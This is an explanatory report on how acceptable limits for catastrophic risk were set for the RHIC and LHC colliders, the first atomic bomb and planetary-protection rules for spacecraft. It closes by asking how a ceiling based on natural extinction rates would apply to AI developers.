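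The alarm began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether RHIC could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and raised a different hypothetical danger, a particle called a strangelet, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The *Sunday Times* followed with the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999), Brookhaven answered that there was "no chance" of disaster, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how questions about safety kept spreading in the media. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, studied the same question separately.

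Some nuclear physicists had a similar fear in the 1970s, that an accelerator at Berkeley might create a superdense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that a committee met in private and settled the matter in a one-page report in 1979, five years after the first experiments. When he later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, it couldn't find one. The RHIC reviews were far more open, and other physicists could check the arithmetic in them.

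### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of smaller particle, up quarks and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, normally appears only in particles that decay almost at once. Some theorists have speculated that matter containing all three kinds, called strange matter, could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter.

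The danger depends on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and would sit harmlessly inside a cloud of electrons. A negative one could start a chain reaction:

1. It attracts a nearby nucleus and absorbs it.
2. The nucleus makes its charge positive, so it stops absorbing matter.
3. It captures electrons until its charge is negative again.
4. It attracts the next nucleus, and the cycle repeats.

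In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculate that the Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven's reviewers thought a catastrophe from strange matter extremely unlikely. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for one. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to come to rest, their most stable form must be negatively charged, and a collision must be able to make one. The reviewers considered the last condition the least plausible because RHIC's collisions are far too hot for a strangelet to survive.

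They also made a rough calculation. In earlier experiments, each additional proton or neutron that joined a clump cut the probability of the clump forming to about 0.02 of its previous value. They assume a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. A typical dangerous strangelet would have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Starting from a clump of two, which forms easily, the chance per collision is

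0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46

RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one such strangelet was about 2 × 10^−35. That chance is negligible, but the estimate is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and Dar and colleagues thought physicists understood the forces between quarks too poorly to say with confidence whether strangelets are stable.

### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

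Both groups therefore looked for natural collisions like RHIC's. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include some heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its surface contains iron. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, although Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there about 10^28 times in five billion years, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

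A strangelet made on the Moon would probably be moving fast and break up before it came to rest. The calculation allows for this by assuming that it is a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of 10^22 collisions. If each has a probability p of producing a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have produced about 10^22 × p of them. Requiring this to be no more than one gives p < 10^−22. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10^−11 on the chance of catastrophe over ten years.

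This bound holds only if iron is a good substitute for gold and the older accelerator's energy is a good substitute for RHIC's. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the bound rises to 10^−5. If the lower energy is acceptable but one of the nuclei must be as heavy as gold, the bound is 2 × 10^−6. If both restrictions apply, the Moon gives no useful bound.

Dar and colleagues found another gap. At RHIC two beams collide head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. On the Moon a moving nucleus hits a stationary one, and whatever forms at the centre of the collision moves at nearly the speed of light. If strangelets form only at the centre, every one made on the Moon would have broken up, while those made at RHIC could survive.

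They instead considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made in one would drift through the surrounding gas, end up in a newly forming star and eventually make the star explode. They calculated that the probability of a star like the Sun containing a strangelet is 10^16 × p. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so over 10 billion years strangelets would destroy an average of about 2.5 × 10^16 × p of them per year. Astronomers observe fewer than five exploding stars per galaxy per thousand years, and would have noticed another 2.5 in that time from an unknown cause. This gives p < 10^−19, which puts the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10^−9 per year, or 2 × 10^−8 over ten years. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause visible explosions, the bound could be a hundred times weaker.

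The argument from exploding stars also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after one second would never reach a star. If it were made at RHIC, it would have plenty of time to hit solid matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues admit that under the worst assumptions neither the Moon nor the stars give a fully satisfactory bound. They call those assumptions contrived and base their case on theory.

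Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for further flaws. One assumption behind the bound from exploding stars is that a strangelet survives collisions if it moves slower than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound varies with the cube of this speed, so if the true limit is ten times lower, the bound is a thousand times weaker. Kent argues that no bound deserves more confidence than the assumptions behind it. A bound of 1 in 50 million is believable only if the chance that a crucial assumption is wrong is also below about 1 in 50 million. Physicists don't normally work to that standard, and they ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right in everyday research.

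Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, rejects multiplying the bounds by the low probabilities from theory, which would make the risk look much smaller. He argues that the arguments are not independent, because one surprise about how hundreds of quarks behave together could undermine several of them at once. He was still not seriously worried, because the experts agreed that there was no danger.

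### A "comfortable margin of error"

The first version of the Brookhaven review, from October 1999, gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the revised version. One was an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth, which the reviewers said left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent has a guess about how they came to write this. If a catastrophe at RHIC had been almost certain, the Moon would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets and would have had a chance of around e^−10,000 of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out only a near-certain catastrophe, even though the tiny figure sounds overwhelmingly reassuring. If the risk at RHIC was 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon was one, and the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving.

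The revised bounds use the same cut-off of one expected strangelet. At that cut-off, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence by the standards that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to the human record. They rejected an extinction rate only if its relative likelihood fell below a threshold of between one in ten and one in a million. Applying those thresholds to the Moon would multiply each bound by 2.3 to 13.8. The revised bound of 1 in 100,000 would rise to between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 7,200.

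Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound of 2 × 10^−9 per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time is 63%.

After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they had not tried to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had relied partly on the first version when it authorised the experiments, and he knew of no attempt to have them reauthorised. The laboratory's website still linked to the first version in April 2003. Fifteen years after the original scare, a critic quoted in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the* (2014) objected that the assessment had "lacked independence" and was badly out of date.

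### Nature as evidence and nature as a standard

Participants in the RHIC debate used cosmic rays to judge how likely the collider was to destroy the Earth, and asteroid impacts to judge what risk of a man-made catastrophe would be acceptable. The frequency of asteroid impacts is not evidence about strangelets, and the Moon's survival under cosmic rays doesn't show whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth taking.

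Evidence from nature works best when the natural process closely matches the artificial one. Some people feared that RHIC might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Cosmic rays have collided about 10^47 times under comparable conditions in the region from which such a collapse would already have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by this number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the probability that RHIC would trigger a collapse. This argument avoids the gaps in the strangelet bounds because it doesn't depend on how fast the products of a collision move or whether they later meet a star.

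AI developers can't use this kind of evidence, because no natural process has run AI systems for billions of years. They can still use the asteroid standard, since it doesn't depend on how a technology works. But someone has to justify the standard on moral grounds, and developers need other evidence that their systems meet it.

### The asteroid test and its variants

Kent calls the general idea the argument of dominant risk. Humanity already faces some risk of extinction, so an additional risk that is smaller may seem acceptable. He records four versions, in which the new risk must be:

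- smaller than existing risks
- very small compared with existing risks
- smaller than natural risks that nobody can at present avoid
- very small compared with those natural risks

The versions based on all existing risks are much more permissive, because existing risks include nuclear war. They also become more permissive as people make the world more dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the risk of extinction for the year may have been at least 1 in 3,000, they would have allowed a very dangerous experiment.

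The asteroid test follows from the versions based on natural risks. Kent takes large asteroids to be the greatest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well. Astronomers at the time put the chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid at about 10^−8 per year. Some people might survive, which could lower the extinction risk by up to a factor of ten, so the estimate is between 10^−9 and 10^−8 per year. The test uses the lower figure, so a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 10^−9 per year or, in the more cautious version, very small compared with 10^−9.

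Kent reports that several people involved in making policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the strangelet bounds. His example is a 17 February 2000 memo from W. Pratt and others at Brookhaven to T. Ludlam and Marburger. He found no comparison with the limits on other hazardous activities in either group's paper or in Marburger's public statement.

The bounds do not pass the test as easily as the test's supporters might have hoped. The table spreads each ten-year bound evenly over the decade and uses the world population at the time, six billion.

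| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Bound per year | Expected deaths over ten years | Compared with 10^−9 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10^−11 | 2 × 10^−12 | 0.12 | 500 times lower |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction | 2 × 10^−8 | 2 × 10^−9 | 120 | 2 times higher |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction | 2 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−7 | 12,000 | 200 times higher |
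| Moon, gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−7 | 12,000 | 200 times higher |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10^−5 | 10^−6 | 60,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| Moon, gold on iron, RHIC energy | none | none | – | – |

Only one bound is below 10^−9. The main bound from exploding stars narrowly fails but would pass with a threshold of 10^−8, so the result depends on whether an asteroid impact would certainly kill everyone or would do so only one time in ten. Since these are upper bounds, a failure means only that the evidence was too weak to show RHIC met the standard.

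Calogero proposed a stricter version, in which a man-made risk should be smaller than the natural one by an additional factor of between ten and ten thousand. Taking the natural risk as 10^−8 per year, he would approve a worthwhile project if he had a reliable guarantee that its risk of ultimate catastrophe was below 10^−12, or 1 in a trillion, per year. He expected some people to demand a risk of zero, as Russell later seemed to do for AI. He replied that every human act, including breathing, has some tiny probability of ending the world.

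He meant this limit only for large projects, of which there are few. If each of six billion people took a 1 in a trillion risk every year, the total risk would be 0.6% per year, or about 45% over a century. He was thinking of experiments in molecular biology that a small group could carry out.

Calogero also distinguishes the asteroid risk from the collider risk. Asteroid impacts recur, so their rate is a frequency. Much of the doubt about RHIC concerned a fixed fact, whether dangerous strangelets can exist. If they can't, the risk is zero however long the machine runs. Dividing a ten-year bound by ten therefore gives a yearly figure that isn't a frequency, which makes it harder to compare with the asteroid rate.

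### Kent's objections to the test

Kent's main objection is that the danger from asteroids, which may already be distressingly high, doesn't entitle anyone to add a danger that people could easily avoid. Few people think that unavoidable natural risks excuse deliberately exposing others to avoidable ones. This raises the wider question of whether natural hazards can set a limit for the risks that people create.

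He illustrates the objection with ordinary deaths. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, mostly from natural causes. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered these. Among six billion people, natural deaths would average at least 50 million a year, so the industry would add at most one death for every 5,000 natural ones. The example therefore also counts against the stricter versions of the test, which require the new risk to be very small compared with the old one.

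The American safety goals for reactors also compare an industry's deaths with a background rate, and 1 in 5,000 is below their limit of 0.1%. But a plant could not get a licence just by meeting those goals, whereas Kent's imaginary industry treats the comparison as a complete defence.

He also objects that the test treats the asteroid risk as either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate. Astronomers were already searching for dangerous asteroids, and engineers were considering how to deflect them. Once people can prevent an impact, the remaining risk depends partly on how much they choose to spend on prevention. Their willingness to spend anything suggests that they don't find the natural risk fully acceptable.

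Kent did not think these objections settled the matter. He found that many thoughtful people accept some version of the argument and many equally thoughtful people consider it irrational. He agreed with the second group but said the test deserved a more careful discussion than he had given it. He thought nobody could legitimately use it to justify a risk of catastrophe until something close to a consensus supported it.

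### Limits based on expected deaths

Kent's own approach is to calculate expected deaths. The main bound from exploding stars, a probability of 2 × 10^−8, allows up to 120 of them. For one person, a risk of that size is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

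Kent defends the multiplication by asking what would have happened if RHIC were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through a radiation leak. He is sure no government would have allowed it, and he guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. Risk analysts normally assume that a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. On that assumption, a 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk has to be less than about 1.6 × 10^−10.

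He derives a much stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste. These rules required the risk from unlikely natural events at a disposal site, such as an earthquake, to stay below 1 in a million per year. Such an event would typically kill about five people. Holding extinction to the same number of expected deaths gives

10^−6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 per year

which is ten million times stricter than Russell's limit for AI. Kent says the acceptable risk should be far below even this.

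The calculation depends on reading the waste rule as a limit on expected deaths. If the rule instead limits the risk to each exposed person, applying it to everyone on Earth would allow an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year, a billion times more than the first reading allows. The rule's figures are meant to protect the small group of people most at risk, so this looser reading fits their purpose at least as well. Kent would answer that killing everybody is worse than killing five people, and that a limit for catastrophes must account for this.

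His strictest limit includes future generations. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity could last another billion years. The number of lives at stake is then

10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^17

This is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10^−15 to 10^−22 per year. Kent calls the extension controversial. It assumes that preventing a person from ever existing is as bad as killing someone, and that people can say something useful about the next billion years.

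### The reply from benefits

One reply is that Kent counts the harm a risk could cause but ignores the benefits of taking it. No risk is worth taking without some benefit, so a rule that looks only at harm will always be too cautious.

Kent considers this partly fair. He doesn't think it affects the argument about 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 bystanders already know that the collider might produce valuable science. But he accepts that 10^−15 could be too strict. Basic research sometimes leads to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance of such a discovery may be much larger than 10^−15.

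Even a small expected benefit changes the result. If a year of experiments had a 1 in a million chance of leading to a discovery that saved 100,000 lives, the expected gain would be 0.1 lives. If only people now alive are counted, this gain would balance an extinction risk of about 1.7 × 10^−11, or 17,000 times Kent's limit. Kent points out that experiments might also have unlikely but very harmful results other than the feared catastrophe, so the expected benefit could be smaller or even negative.

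He adds that a favourable balance of benefits can show only that a risk is worth taking, whereas the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible.

Another objection is that such strict limits would halt many human activities. Kent thinks this objection is premature, because more theoretical work and a cautious early phase of experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal. Calogero wanted one team of experts to assess the risk and a separate team to try its hardest to prove the experiment dangerous. He thought this should happen before laboratories had spent so much that cancelling became very difficult.

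### Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb

In the 1940s, scientists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether an explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans, and someone apparently chose a limit for the acceptable risk. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to the magazine Nautilus, she reported that he would go ahead only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million. Kent gives the same figure, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

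The number probably didn't come from a calculation. The physicists who studied the problem gave strong reasons to think such a reaction couldn't sustain itself, but they published no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Compton's figure of three in a million is still evidence of the risk a responsible official thought he could defend. He apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent knew of no controversy when it appeared. A three-in-a-million risk from a single explosion equals 3,000 years of risk at the asteroid test's limit of 10^−9 per year. Compton was deciding in wartime, with a possible German bomb in mind, while Brookhaven could have postponed its experiments with little harm to anyone except physicists.

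### CERN's case for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN faced the same questions about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which is more powerful than RHIC. The argument from exploding stars is much weaker for the LHC, because cosmic rays seldom reach such high energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that the LHC's safety margin for collisions between lead nuclei was about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's. With that smaller margin, their main bound allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. They recommended finding better arguments.

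CERN commissioned *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) from six physicists, five of them from other institutions. It then asked for an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which it received shortly before the LHC started. Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiments, but four of the five reviewers in 2008 worked in CERN's theory division.

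The 2008 review uses cosmic-ray collisions as evidence that the LHC is safe. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10^17 proton collisions. Cosmic rays energetic enough to produce equivalent collisions have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, which is equal to about 100,000 LHC programmes. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 10^31 programmes.

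The difference in speed that weakened the Moon argument also applies to microscopic black holes. Cosmic rays would create fast ones that might pass straight through the Earth, while the LHC might create slow ones that stayed. Ellis and colleagues answer that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe the stars today.

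For strangelets, the reviewers could use results from RHIC. Its collisions produced particles in almost exactly the proportions expected from a very hot source, where a cold, fragile strangelet is unlikely to form. LHC collisions would be at least as hot, with fewer protons and neutrons in the hot region, so they were even less likely to produce one. This evidence was much better than what was available in 1999, but physicists could collect it only by running the experiment that people had feared.

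Ellis and colleagues conclude that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. They state this as a finding of physics and do not compare a probability with an acceptable limit. If the risk is zero, no limit is needed and the asteroid test is irrelevant. A limit matters only when experts can't rule out a catastrophe, and Russell believes AI developers are in that position.

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The public radio station WSHU (2026) reports a total of over 300 trillion collisions. The Earth's survival doesn't show which limit was right, because even a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet would almost certainly have finished safely.

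## Natural transfer of microbes as a standard for spacecraft

Physicists assessing colliders used cosmic rays as evidence of safety, while the asteroid test set a standard for acceptable risk. The natural transfer of rock between planets by meteorites can serve both purposes for spacecraft, because the rock may contain living microbes and spacecraft can carry microbes too.

*Infecting Other Worlds* (American Scientist, 2001), by the planetary scientists Richard Greenberg and Randall Tufts, proposed a "natural contamination standard". They argued that exploration does no harm as long as people are much less likely than nature to infect another world with microbes from Earth. They wanted a middle course between two other principles. In the early 1960s, Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman had asked for a 99.9% chance that missions would study Martian life before contaminating the planet. Greenberg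 and Tufts thought this self-serving, because it protected alien life only until people had satisfied their curiosity. The other principle was an absolute ban on interference, which they called the "prime directive" after *Star Trek*. Applied strictly, it would probably end the exploration of some of the most interesting planets and moons.

Greenberg and Tufts required the risk of spacecraft transferring microbes to be "substantially smaller" than the risk of natural transfer, though they didn't specify by how much. Their standard is stricter than the natural ceiling proposed for AI, which allows a technology's extinction risk to equal the natural rate.

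### How rock travels between planets

When a large asteroid or comet hits a planet, it can throw pieces of crust into space fast enough to escape the planet's gravity. Some of them eventually land on another planet. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* (2009) roughly estimates how often rocks from Mars reach the Earth this way. About 500 meteorites heavier than half a kilogram hit the Earth each year. Of 210 that people saw fall in densely populated regions between 1815 and 1960, three came from Mars. The assessment rounds this to one in 100, or about five Martian meteorites a year. Because the estimate is based on only three rocks, the true number could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

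A microbe inside such a rock would have to survive the launch, the journey and the landing. Several Martian meteorites show little damage from the launch, and the Earth's atmosphere heats only their outer few millimetres. The journey is probably the greatest danger. The Martian meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space, and during that time radioactive minerals in the rock would have slowly damaged the DNA of anything living inside. Even so, *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with little resistance to radiation, could last six million years in these conditions.

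Simulations suggest that about 1% of the material thrown off Mars reaches Earth within 16,000 years, and 0.01% within 100 years. Natural transfer of living microbes is therefore plausible, but nobody has found convincing evidence of life in any meteorite.

### Loose for Mars, strict for Europa

Rock travels from Earth to Mars less often than from Mars to Earth, partly because it has to escape stronger gravity and a thicker atmosphere. It should still have made the trip many times, especially in the early solar system, when impacts were more common. Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?* describes an argument that some Earth bacteria are probably on Mars already, carried there by debris from ancient impacts. If rocks have repeatedly contaminated Mars, a spacecraft could carry some microbes and still be much less likely than the rocks to infect the planet.

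Natural transfer of microbes to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, is much harder than transfer to Mars. Europa is far more distant and has almost no atmosphere to slow an arriving rock, and any surviving microbe would need a way through the ice. Greenberg and Tufts accepted that natural transfer might be so rare that their standard would be "impossibly stringent" for Europa. But they added that microbes from a spacecraft might find it equally hard to survive there, so a mission could still meet the standard. They gave no rate of natural transfer for Mars or Europa.

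Even if the natural rate were known, the result would depend on the period chosen for the comparison. Suppose meteorites bring live microbes to Mars once every million years on average. The chance of a natural delivery in any 50 years is then 1 in 20,000, so a mission with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars would be twice as risky as nature and would fail. Over a billion years a natural delivery is practically certain, so the same mission would pass. The 50-year period suits the aim of limiting what people add to the present rate, while the billion-year period suits the question of whether Mars has been free of Earth life until now.

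The strict result for Europa also makes sense because microbes would spread through its ocean around the whole moon, whereas they might contaminate only part of Mars, according to the National Academies' *Goals of and Rationales for Planetary Protection Policies*. The standard's strictness here is partly luck, because it is based on how hard a place is for meteorites to infect and not on how much damage an infection would do.

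### The limits that space agencies use

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines for avoiding it, but they are not legally binding. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* traces the early limits, and COSPAR (2026) gives the current ones.

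| Date | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Chance of even one live organism aboard a lander | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1964 | Chance that an unsterilised orbiter or flyby craft hits the planet | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1969 | Chance of contaminating a planet during the period of exploration, all missions together | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2026 | Default chance of contamination where no other limit applies | 1 in 1,000 |
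| 2026 | Chance of a live organism reaching a warm enough part of an icy world within 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2026 | Heat-resistant spores on the surfaces of an ordinary Mars lander | 300,000 |

Engineers originally calculated the chance of contamination by multiplying several factors:

P = N × R × S × I × E × G

N is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that survive it. S is the chance that an organism survives the flight, I is the chance that the spacecraft hits the planet, E is the chance that the organism escapes from the spacecraft, and G is the chance that it then grows.

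The last factor caused the most trouble. In 1978 American scientists put it below 1 in 10 billion for most of the Martian surface and at 1 in 10 million for the polar caps. If a lander carries 300,000 organisms and every factor except N and G is cautiously set to 1, its chance of contaminating Mars is at most 1 in 33,000 on most of the surface and 3 in 100 at the poles. The heat treatment used on the Viking landers in the 1970s cut the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, which would reduce the polar risk to 3 in a million.

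The 1978 values were subjective. Estimates of G had varied by up to ten orders of magnitude since 1964, more than the estimates of how lethal a supereruption would be. In 1984, COSPAR stopped using the calculation as its main method and sorted missions into categories with fixed procedures. Mars landers must now meet the spore limit in the table, or a limit of 30 spores if they look for living organisms or visit places where Earth microbes might grow. Spore counts are easy to check but incomplete, because laboratory cultures can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population.

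In September 2026 NASA began to return to probability limits. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission and asked for wider recommendations by December (reproduced in Cowing 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). The same day, COSPAR's expert panel endorsed a similar option for Mars alongside the spore limits (Cowing 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). A mission would be able to qualify by showing that its chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years was no more than 1 in 10,000. The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's Bureau.

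Isaacman's limit applies to something different from the original one, although he described it as a return to it. The 1964 limit was on the chance of a single live organism being aboard. A lander with 300,000 live spores would certainly exceed that limit, but it could meet the new one if almost none of the spores could grow on Mars. A limit for each mission also doesn't cap the total risk from all missions. Ten missions at 1 in 10,000 would use up the total risk that COSPAR allowed for a planet in 1969, which it divided among the spacefaring nations.

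None of these numbers came from the rate at which meteorites carry microbes. Greenberg and Tufts traced the 1 in 10,000 figure to Sagan and Coleman's calculation, which started from an arbitrary 99.9%. Isaacman attributed it to the limits of heat sterilisation in the 1960s. An American committee recommended the same figure for Europa in 2000 and cited the 1964 resolution. Several of its members told Greenberg and Tufts that the figure was a compromise between their personal judgements, and that they had added the citation afterwards to make it look objective.

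COSPAR never adopted the natural contamination standard for outgoing spacecraft, partly because the main purpose of its policy is to protect the search for life. COSPAR states that the policy does not protect other worlds "for their own sake". Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, told Scientific American that scientists who bring Earth material along risk mistaking it for alien life. A bacterium that left Florida on a spacecraft last year can spoil an experiment even if meteorites carried its distant relatives to Mars three billion years ago.

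Strict rules also cost money. In *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019) found estimates that put the cost at 3% to 14% of a Mars mission's budget. Critics worried more about lost research, because the rules encouraged planners to choose less interesting landing sites.

### Martian meteorites and Mars samples

COSPAR does use natural transfer in a rule about bringing samples to Earth. For samples from small bodies and icy worlds, it asks six questions, including whether equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites. If the evidence favours a yes, the samples don't need to be contained. This is the closest the official rules come to Greenberg and Tufts's idea, although the rule doesn't compare the amount that arrives naturally with the amount a mission brings back.

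Mars samples get no such exemption, though some scientists think the same reasoning should apply to them. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch told SpaceRef that there is probably not much danger, since Martian meteorites "come to us all the time".

At a rate of five a year, about ten million Martian meteorites have landed during the two million years of the genus *Homo*, and none has wiped out humanity. If each had a probability p of doing so, the survival formula gives a chance of e^(−10,000,000p) of surviving them all. With a relative likelihood cutoff of one in ten, p is below about 1 in 4 million. This bound would be reassuring for a sample returned from Mars, provided the sample was no more dangerous than a meteorite.

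The 2009 National Academies assessment rejects that condition. A sample would spend less than a year in space, protected inside a container, while most meteorites from Mars take hundreds of thousands of years or more to reach Earth. Any microbes in the sample would be much more likely to arrive alive. The assessment adds that scientists can't tell whether living Martian organisms have ever reached Earth, or whether they did any damage in the distant past. It therefore recommends isolating the samples until tests show that they are harmless.

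This objection weakens the bound a great deal. In the simulations, 0.01% of the material thrown off Mars reached the Earth within 100 years and at least 1% reached it eventually, so at most about 1 in 100 of the rocks that landed arrived that quickly. If only those rocks are a fair comparison, the human record contains no more than about 100,000 of them, and the bound rises to at least 1 in 43,000. Fewer still arrived in under a year, so the bound for a sample that fresh is even weaker. The Moon bounds for RHIC weakened in the same way.

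The samples may also come from places more likely to hold life, because scientists can choose where to collect, whereas an impact throws up whatever rock it hits. The National Academies' *The Potential for Large-Scale Effects* (1997) predicted that later missions would go where living organisms were more plausible, so precautions might become more important over time.

The 1997 report still considered the danger low, for reasons that don't depend on meteorites. Martian microbes would not have been under selection to infect animals, and they would face intense competition from organisms already adapted to the Earth. But the report advised caution until scientists could reduce the risk effectively to zero, which is close to the standard Russell later suggested for AI. Such a cautious rule is workable because scientists can study contained samples without first proving them safe.

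### Why the comparison is weaker for AI

Disputes over Martian meteorites are about how closely the transfer of microbes by meteorite resembles their transfer by spacecraft. In both cases, living microbes travel from one world to another, so the history of natural transfer is evidence about the harm a spacecraft might do. If Earth microbes have reached Mars many times and died, those on a spacecraft will probably die too. If they survived and spread, Mars has had Earth life for a long time and a spacecraft would change less. Frequent natural transfer is therefore a reason to expect less biological harm from a mission, as well as a reason for a looser limit.

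Asteroids provide no such evidence about AI. A higher estimate of the impact rate would raise the ceiling and let developers impose more risk, with no new reason to believe that their systems were safe.

Applied strictly to AI, the natural contamination standard would allow no risk at all, because AI systems don't arise in nature. This is even stricter than the standard's likely result for Europa. The natural ceiling allows some risk only because it is based on the rate of natural extinction events, which have nothing in common with an AI catastrophe except the number of people they would kill.

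## What the ceiling would demand of AI developers

To apply the natural ceiling to AI, a regulator would have to turn it into a limit that a particular company could meet or break. The ceiling is a yearly rate, which is hard to apply to AI because much of the feared risk would come all at once.

### One-off risks and a yearly limit

A one-off extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 from launching the first superintelligent system would equal a century of natural risk at 1 in a million per year. The launch would exactly meet the ceiling if a regulator spread that risk over 100 years, but would exceed it a hundredfold if the regulator counted all of it in the year of the launch.

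The more generous accounting can be defended because a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens humanity's expected survival by about 100 years out of a million, as much as an extra risk of 1 in a million per year for a century would. But the people alive at the launch bear the whole one-off risk. An 80-year-old with ten years left to live would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the launch, and only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a natural extinction during those ten years. Someone born fifty years later would face no risk from the launch.

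Spreading a launch's risk over many years also uses up the allowance for those years. If a launch in 2027 uses the whole allowance for a century, nobody may launch another risky system until 2127. Otherwise, a company could launch an equally dangerous system every year, spread each one's risk over the following century, and appear to comply every time while imposing a risk of 1 in 10,000 each year.

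If the ceiling covered a long enough period, it would allow any risk short of certain extinction. At a natural rate of 1 in a million per year, for example, the risk adds up to a 10% chance of extinction over about 105,000 years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that a limit covering a shorter period should be stricter, because less of the total harm falls within it. They suggest that 12 months might suit a company's business cycle, but a 12-month limit would miss an attack with a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

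Some of the risk from AI may continue every year rather than occur only once. McAleese considers a future in which hardware is so cheap that anyone can build a superintelligent system at home. A yearly ceiling would fit that continuing risk much better than it fits a one-off risk.

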